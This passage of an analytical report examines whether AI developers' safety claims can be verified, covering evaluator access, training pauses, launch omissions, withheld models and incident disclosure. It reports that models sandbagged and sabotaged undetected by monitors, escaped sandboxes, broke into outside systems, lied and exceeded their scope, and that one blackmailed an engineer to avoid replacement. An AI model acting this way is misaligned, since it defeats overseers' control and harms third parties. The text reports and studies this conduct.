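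Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That is about 16% to 23% of the length Amodei recommends for everyone, though the company said the period could grow. The difference is a rough measure of how much less delay Anthropic was prepared to accept without its rivals.

### What the evaluators had received by December 2026

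The promise of embedded evaluators is the easiest part of the essay to check. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, was working inside Anthropic by mid-October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
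|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only what each assessment needs |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed, but not merely because they are unfavourable |

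Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes terms close to what Amodei promised. But he promised a standing arrangement, and two months of access can't show whether it will last through a serious disagreement. Anthropic's other evaluators had fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, could investigate only narrow questions and needed Anthropic's permission to publish.

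OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that they had not received employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The programme is a first phase, so OpenAI could still extend the access.

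The negotiations are revealing because neither company expected the public to see them. Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals.

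Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators familiar to it controlled their own conclusions. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. One of the sources said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October, before Reuters published its article. If the sources are right, Anthropic's initial private position was more guarded than Amodei's essay, but the terms it finally gave METR were much closer to the essay.

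The evaluators' independence is also in question. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's Faculty business leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued publicly against such commercial ties. Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but The American Conservative claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture that amount.

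Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can punish the bank. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which matters to a company that sells itself on safety, but it can't fine the company or stop a launch. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, and its promise has some credibility mainly because doing so would embarrass the company.

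### Support for a slowdown, with conditions

Several calls for a slowdown in mid-2026 were narrower than the headlines suggested. In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit if AI developers were able to slow down or pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reported that the company wanted the leading developers to coordinate and did not offer to pause alone.

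In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter about the risks of AI that automates its own development. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Some individuals went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that survival required companies to coordinate a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

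Hassabis had taken a similar position in January 2026, when an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. He said he thought he would. A promise to join a pause that probably won't happen has a low expected cost. If a pause would cost a company $10 billion and there is a 1% chance that everyone else will agree, the expected cost of the promise is $100 million.

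Conditions can still be sincere. Axios reports that many American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, and someone who believes this has a good reason to insist on a joint agreement. To judge sincerity, outsiders can look at whether the company helps bring the condition about, for example by paying for ways to verify a pause or by supporting a law that would bind it and its competitors. Letting METR in is a modest step of this kind. Google, which signed the White House accord, could support Hassabis's position by backing a binding version.

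Musk qualified his support differently. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not address Amodei's first concern, recursive self-improvement. That takes place inside the companies, so a model the public never sees can still help to build the next one.

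### Are the leaders hypocrites?

A company can want regulation and still oppose a particular bill because it is badly drafted. If that is the real reason, the company should be able to name the changes it needs and support the bill once it gets them. Anthropic roughly did this with SB 1047. OpenAI objected mainly to a state making the rules, so the fair test was whether it would support binding federal rules instead. Its 2025 request for protection from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation suggests it wasn't yet willing to. OpenAI did not call for mandatory national rules until two years after it opposed SB 1047.

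Google's lobbying is weak evidence against Hassabis, because he probably has little control over it. He could publicly disagree with Google's position on a bill, but he would risk losing influence inside the company. The other leaders can't use this defence. Musk, for example, controls xAI and could have it campaign for a safety law.

Support for regulation can also be self-interested. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The American Conservative, which opposes Amodei's plan, applies this argument to AI and predicts that the rules would strangle new companies. If complying with a law cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, but only about 0.03% for Anthropic at its revenue pace in the first half of 2026.

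Amodei replies that California's and New York's laws spare small companies because their main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such thresholds free them from the burden. Even with an exemption, a speed limit could benefit the leading companies. If every developer has to wait 90 days at the same level of capability, the leader waits first and the others wait later, so their order could stay the same. Anthropic was among the leaders when Amodei made the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but argues that his moral concerns and financial interests conflict too much for anyone to rely on him to restrain the industry.

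Amodei's support for a rule reveals less about his motives if the rule might help Anthropic, though that doesn't make it a bad rule. His position on lawsuits is more informative. In Part 2, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from liability and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Companies with many customers and powerful models have the most to fear from such lawsuits, so this position is hard to explain as an attempt to burden smaller rivals. It is also close to the opposite of what OpenAI supported in Illinois. If Congress offers AI companies immunity in exchange for accepting national safety rules, Anthropic will have to choose between Amodei's position and a valuable legal protection.

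## Product announcements, withheld models, pauses and refused contracts

Companies write launch posts to sell models, so the posts are unlikely to open with the model's faults. But leading developers usually publish a technical document as well, and outsiders can compare the two to see what the company left out of the launch post. They can also examine cases where a company gave up sales by withholding a model, stopping its training or turning down a customer.

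### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the system "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". An aligned model does what its developers and users intend.

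The post's opening paragraphs include a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

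OpenAI left the 62.7% out of its post and mentioned its choice of harness in a footnote. Its table put the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although both scores came from the standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW calls 62.7% against 7.8% the fair comparison and admits that it had repeated the 99.9% without the caveat.

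OpenAI has a reasonable argument for using its own settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes a game in which Sol solved all six levels with those settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. If customers get the same settings, the higher score may be a better guide to what they are buying. But a fair table would then give rivals their best settings too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 rose from 30.16% to 99.95% with the company's own harness, the software around the model. The vendor's claim about its own product is unverified, but if it is right, the harness could account for the whole gap between Opus 5 and Astra in OpenAI's table.

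The omission looks more like a marketing habit than an attempt to hide a bad result, since Astra was far ahead of Sol on either harness. OpenAI's launch post quoted ARC Prize's praise for the model, but ARC Prize also said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

OpenAI's own table also doesn't support its claim that Astra is the world's most intelligent model. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. OpenAI gave even less evidence for calling Astra the "most aligned" model. It listed six alignment results but gave rivals' scores for only one, a test OpenAI had designed, and that comparison included no Google model.

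### What OpenAI put in the longer documents

OpenAI published two more documents about Astra on the same day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens with the news that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The fifth of the overview's seven points is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. The launch post includes a milder version of this admission near the end.

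OpenAI left more out of the launch post on the question of whether Astra stays within its instructions. The post highlighted a test in which Sol attacked systems outside its assigned target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), readers could also find these results:

- In a test of how models respond to warnings and access restrictions, Astra tried to get round the barrier in 19% of runs, against 64% for Sol.
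- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that its low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

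AISI's results show that a score of zero on one test establishes little. OpenAI's test used two planted services in a hacking exercise, and AISI found attacks when it changed the setting. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to say that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. AISI cautioned that Astra often suspected its environment was simulated and might behave differently in a real one.

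### An Anthropic launch and a Google launch

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it called the model the world's best for coding, said it was 65% less likely than an earlier model to take shortcuts on certain tasks, and briefly mentioned extra safeguards. The finding that made headlines was in the system card. In a scenario staged by Anthropic, Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs. The card also disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the underlying problem before launch.

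Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to paying subscribers in August 2025. Its announcement was more candid about performance than OpenAI's was about ARC-AGI-3. A related model had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google said that the faster version on sale reached only bronze. On safety, it said only in general terms that it was examining the risks of more capable models. Readers had to open the model card to learn that Deep Think had reached Google's early-warning threshold for helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

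All three companies left their most alarming results out of their announcements and published them in technical documents, so the omissions do little to distinguish one company from another. The technical documents are better evidence, especially when they include criticism from testers the company doesn't control. A company that cared only about its reputation could have left out Apollo's advice about Opus 4, and few people would have known.

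### What the companies gave up

Seven decisions in 2026 had a more obvious cost than publishing a document.

| Decision | What the company gave up | For how long | Who confirmed it | What followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Sales of the model to the public | No end date at launch | Anthropic and organisations with access | Anthropic released newer models, including Fable 5 and 5.1 |
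| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (February) | A $200 million contract, and other military work | Still in effect | The Pentagon and two courts | Anthropic won one case, lost another and challenged the loss |
| OpenAI pauses training (summer) | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | It launched Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic pauses some training and outside cyber tests (summer) | Some higher-risk training | Several weeks | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 was available by early September |
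| Meta delays a Muse model (by September) | An earlier launch | Unclear | Mark Zuckerberg | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | OpenAI | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | An October launch | Seven weeks until a successor | OpenAI | It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

In most of these cases, the company that made the sacrifice is also the main source for its size.

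### Pausing after an accident

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI spent part of the summer with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, paused on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it also announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

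OpenAI first told the public about the training pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, so at least some of the company's chips were still in use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI had never published a launch date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how many days the launch slipped.

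A careless company might well have paused too. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another business, and a second break-in through weaknesses the company already knew about could have brought lawsuits and stricter regulation. If 90% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones would pause in that position, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. A reader who initially thought there was a 40% chance that OpenAI was careful would raise that estimate to 50%.

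OpenAI's shortage of computing power is a less convincing explanation. Pausing training frees chips to serve customers, which makes the pause less of a sacrifice, but OpenAI could have moved those chips without announcing that it had found its own security inadequate. The continued hold on the largest run is also mildly favourable evidence, because the company could have ended the pause after two weeks and still received credit for it.

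In August, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on the basis of new security requirements. About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own training environment, and they escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. It published these results in October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The results are embarrassing because OpenAI had relied on the new security requirements to justify restarting the run, so publishing them is some evidence of openness.

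OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had reason to believe that the pause was still in force. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had reviewed OpenAI's internal defences. They found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

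Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, after finding that its models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. In mid-August it had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. The two statements are compatible, because a company can stop some kinds of training without pausing a whole model. Halting the outside evaluations prevents another accidental break-in, but it also deprives the public of one of the few checks that Anthropic doesn't run itself.

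Meta's delay is the hardest to assess. When Zuckerberg mentioned it in September, he cited safety and security as the reasons and suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. The delay helped his argument because it implied that companies can hold back a risky model without an agreement. It may have been a real sacrifice, but to judge that, outsiders would need to know the original launch date and what the tests found.

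### Shelving a model before launch

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of its safety culture than the training pauses, because OpenAI acted on internal results before any customer had used the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) credits the story to The Wall Street Journal, which is slight evidence against the theory that OpenAI shelved the model for publicity, though companies also leak stories that flatter them.

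OpenAI gave up fairly little by withholding GPT-6.1. It had planned an October launch and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so if 6.2 replaced 6.1, the delay was between 17 and 47 days. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Bloomberg quotes the company as saying that 6.1 wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". This is a safety problem, but it is also a quality problem in a product that companies trust with their files.

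However, 6.1 was expected to be much better at working without human help, which business customers want, and OpenAI gave up several weeks of selling it while competing closely with Anthropic. The summer's incidents probably made the decision easier, because another public failure would have hurt OpenAI more in October 2026 than a year earlier. The shelving is therefore weaker evidence of what the company would do in a year without such incidents. OpenAI could strengthen the evidence by publishing both models' results on the tests that 6.1 failed, so outsiders could check whether it had used the delay to fix the problem.

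### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides later disputed how the military could use Claude (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, but Amodei refused to give way. Within hours of the Pentagon's deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits.

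On 3 March the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products from its supply chain under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions, with different results:

- In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had misused one law and had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
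- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

Anthropic challenged the second ruling, and the dispute was still unresolved in mid-November.

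This refusal is better confirmed than any of the pauses, because the government described it in court while opposing Anthropic, and two sets of judges examined the record. According to Steptoe, the Washington court relied partly on two incidents. In one, Claude would not answer questions from researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The government offered these incidents as reasons to distrust the company, but they also suggest that its restrictions affected real work.

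The courts disagreed about why the government acted. The Washington majority concluded that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had no connection with its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). On that account, the refusal hurt Anthropic. If the California court was right, Anthropic's public statements hurt it too, so they were not cheap talk in this case.

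The $200 million is only about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation could cost far more, because it can also force defence contractors to stop using Claude for Pentagon work. Anthropic knew about that threat when it refused. The company also gained: Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart within days, and the dispute made Anthropic more appealing to researchers who dislike military work. But Anthropic could hardly have been sure that these gains would outweigh the losses from a fight with the federal government.

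The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will turn down an important customer, but only one of Amodei's two objections concerned the kind of safety that model testing addresses. He argued that today's models are too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight. His objection to mass surveillance was about civil liberties and would apply equally to a perfectly reliable model. Outsiders cannot tell from either objection whether Anthropic's staff would delay a launch because of a bad test result.

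### When the government decides

A company shows restraint only if it could have done otherwise. Anthropic lost business when the government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, but this doesn't show that Anthropic was willing to give that business up. Its behaviour around such an order can still be revealing, for example if it warns officials about a danger before they ask or tells customers honestly why a model is unavailable. The Pentagon also imposed its exclusion of Claude, although Anthropic had chosen the refusal that led to it.

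OpenAI's delay of Astra seems to have been voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration. But OpenAI's own framework required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, both during development and before release, and California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The decision to classify Astra as Critical may be more informative than the delay, because OpenAI ran and interpreted the tests itself and could probably have defended a lower rating for a few more months.

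### Warnings as advertising

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but said it would not release the model to the public. According to the company, Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also promised them up to $100 million worth of free use.

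Critics saw this as marketing for a powerful product. Sam Altman described Anthropic's approach as selling through fear. His own company, OpenAI, had done something similar in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it for spam and propaganda. The decision brought GPT-2 enormous publicity, and OpenAI released the full model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei worked at OpenAI then and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

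Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to withhold Mythos. It charged participants $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of its best public model. Mythos may have been too costly to offer to everyone. But if a shortage of chips had been the only reason, Anthropic could have sold access to the highest bidders. It gave priority to organisations that could repair software, which fits its stated reason better, although several were also large and valuable customers.

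Defenders of such warnings reply that the warnings would be strange advertising, because they invite regulation, can frighten away customers and can provide evidence for future lawsuits. A carmaker would not normally tell legislators that its new model might kill thousands of people. In October 2025, however, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would suit it. The defenders' argument is therefore strongest when a company warns about its own product and supports rules that would cost it more than its smaller rivals, as Amodei did on liability.

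Outsiders can sometimes check whether a warning is true. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, and Brotli's maintainers later published a record of it and released corrected versions. This confirms the agents could find a dangerous flaw, although the maintainers had already fixed the underlying error in the source code in February without realising it was a security problem. A true warning can still be good advertising, so outsiders learn little about the company's motive from this kind of check.

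The company's later behaviour is more useful. If the danger was only a sales pitch, the company has little reason to keep restrictions that annoy paying customers once the publicity fades. OpenAI launched Astra with its most advanced hacking abilities blocked for ordinary users, five months after Altman criticised Anthropic for doing something similar with Mythos. It also warned customers that the safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions within weeks for people defending computer systems. If it later loosens them for everyone else, it could support that decision by publishing test results showing the danger has fallen.

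## Incidents, employee testimony and court records

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta decided how to announce the models they withheld and the training they paused. Companies have less control over evidence that comes from the victim of a break-in, a former employee or a court. Victims, critics and lawyers also choose what to publish, but seldom for the company's reasons, so outsiders can use their accounts to check its claims.

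### Who revealed the break-ins

In 2026, the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had got into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents broke into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
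| OpenAI: an agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | The Australian government |
| Anthropic: models entered three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | Late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| Meta: a similar breach during testing | Unclear | By late July, according to the testing firm | By mid-September | Meta |

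On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, and it said so the next day, according to the timeline in its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The disclosure was fast, but Hugging Face had already published an account of the break-in and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains. A careless company would probably have come forward too, because the victim was already looking for the attacker.

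OpenAI had more choice about whether to disclose the Medicare case, in which an agent researching medical spending entered a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Nobody in Australia had noticed the incident, which OpenAI found while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. Its decision to tell the agency is therefore better evidence of openness than its quick announcement about Hugging Face.

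But OpenAI was slow to act on what it had found. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which indicate that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone's patient records were involved.

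The Australian government caused some of the remaining delay. Its staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email and nine days to inform the prime minister's office, and one official planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A company that finds a flaw in someone else's system normally gives the owner time to fix it before telling the public. This custom can justify OpenAI's public silence after 10 September, but it doesn't explain the 29 days before, some of which OpenAI may have needed to work out what the agent had done.

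Google and Anthropic make the closest comparison. Both used Irregular, an outside firm that runs security tests, and in both cases the models could reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, found all three cases the next day, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. In Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Irregular said it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

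Google had informed the three businesses, which had the most need to know. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Google argued that it didn't have to tell the public because Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model and nothing had gone wrong with its alignment. But Gemini had guessed a password and entered a real company's service before it stopped. One of Anthropic's three models also stopped when it recognised that its target was real, and Anthropic published that case anyway.

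This is moderately good evidence that Anthropic discloses such incidents more readily than Google does. It would be stronger if Anthropic had disclosed its incidents before OpenAI did. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, when an admission would attract less attention than OpenAI's had, and it used its post to list ways its own incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's. Google could have had the same advantage if it had published in August.

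### OpenAI's new rules on disclosure

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six new cases, one of them from October 2025. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. The six cases did not include the Medicare case, although OpenAI had told Services Australia about it six days earlier.

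According to an Australian official's email, OpenAI promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the longer limit had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI contacted the agency.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, staff report incidents under the framework to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* welcomed the change but noted that the process is internal and voluntary. OpenAI also prioritizes cases that reveal something new, which makes its reports more useful to other researchers, but nobody can use them to measure how often its models misbehave.

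### Warnings that stopped inside the company

In its first statement about the Hugging Face breach, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. On 26 August, it acknowledged that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June also did not lead OpenAI to stop the evaluation.

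OpenAI called its first statement preliminary, and the people who wrote it may not have known about the earlier warnings. But someone who read only that statement would have thought better of OpenAI's internal reporting than the later account justifies. Employees noticed a problem, and the people who could have stopped it either did not hear about it or did not understand it. James Reason would have called this a failure of reporting culture.

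OpenAI's handling of the warnings could also be an ordinary organisational failure at a company where staff see many odd results each week. The warnings look obvious now because everyone knows what followed. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's staff were careless without knowing how many similar warnings the staff received and how they handled the others.

OpenAI published this account under pressure. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, and the next day the company promised a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It delivered a 37-page report about five weeks later. METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked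 Hugging Face* (2026). Their investigation did not cover how staff handled the warnings in May and June, which would have revealed the most about OpenAI's safety culture.

### Why a careful company may report more incidents

Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into outside systems in six of them. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so Anthropic would probably have missed them all and could have truthfully said that it knew of no break-ins.

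The number of incidents a company reports therefore depends on both how many it has and how hard it looks for them. Suppose a careful company has four incidents in a year and finds three, while a careless one has 20 and finds one. If both publish everything they find, the careless company will appear safer because it reports fewer incidents.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, expected better-run nursing teams to make fewer errors in her 1996 study of medication errors in hospitals, but the records showed more. Her explanation was that nurses in those teams were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. Readers who punish a company for each incident it discloses may discourage its rivals from looking for incidents of their own.

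A company can make its incident count easier to interpret by publishing how many runs it searched and letting outsiders check a sample. Anthropic published the number of runs in July and was discussing an independent review with METR. When a victim or journalist reveals an incident first, that is also useful evidence, because it shows that the company either missed the incident or kept it quiet.

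### What OpenAI's leavers could say

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and explained his reasons on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities for some time, and he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Other people familiar with the team's work later supported his more specific complaint that it was short of computing power.

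Leike's broader claim about priorities is harder to check. He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later, and Anthropic benefits when OpenAI looks careless. But someone who thinks his employer is neglecting safety also has reason to join a company he considers more careful, so the move is consistent with either an honest or a self-interested complaint.

In the same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement prohibited those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He estimated that the shares he was risking made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

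Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed by the provision that allowed it and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Executives sign many documents without studying every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he lied. If he told the truth, the chief executive failed to notice a threat to silence former staff, which is also unflattering. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

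The terms also made silence less informative to outsiders. Suppose a former employee is equally likely to have serious concerns or none. If 80% of people with concerns speak out when they are free to, silence lowers the chance that this person has concerns from 50% to 17%. If the exit terms reduce the 80% to 10%, silence lowers that chance only to 47%. The fact that few former OpenAI employees criticised the company before May 2024 was therefore very weak evidence in its favour.

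Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. It publicly renounced them in July 2024, after the dispute at OpenAI made such clauses notorious.

### Letters from current staff

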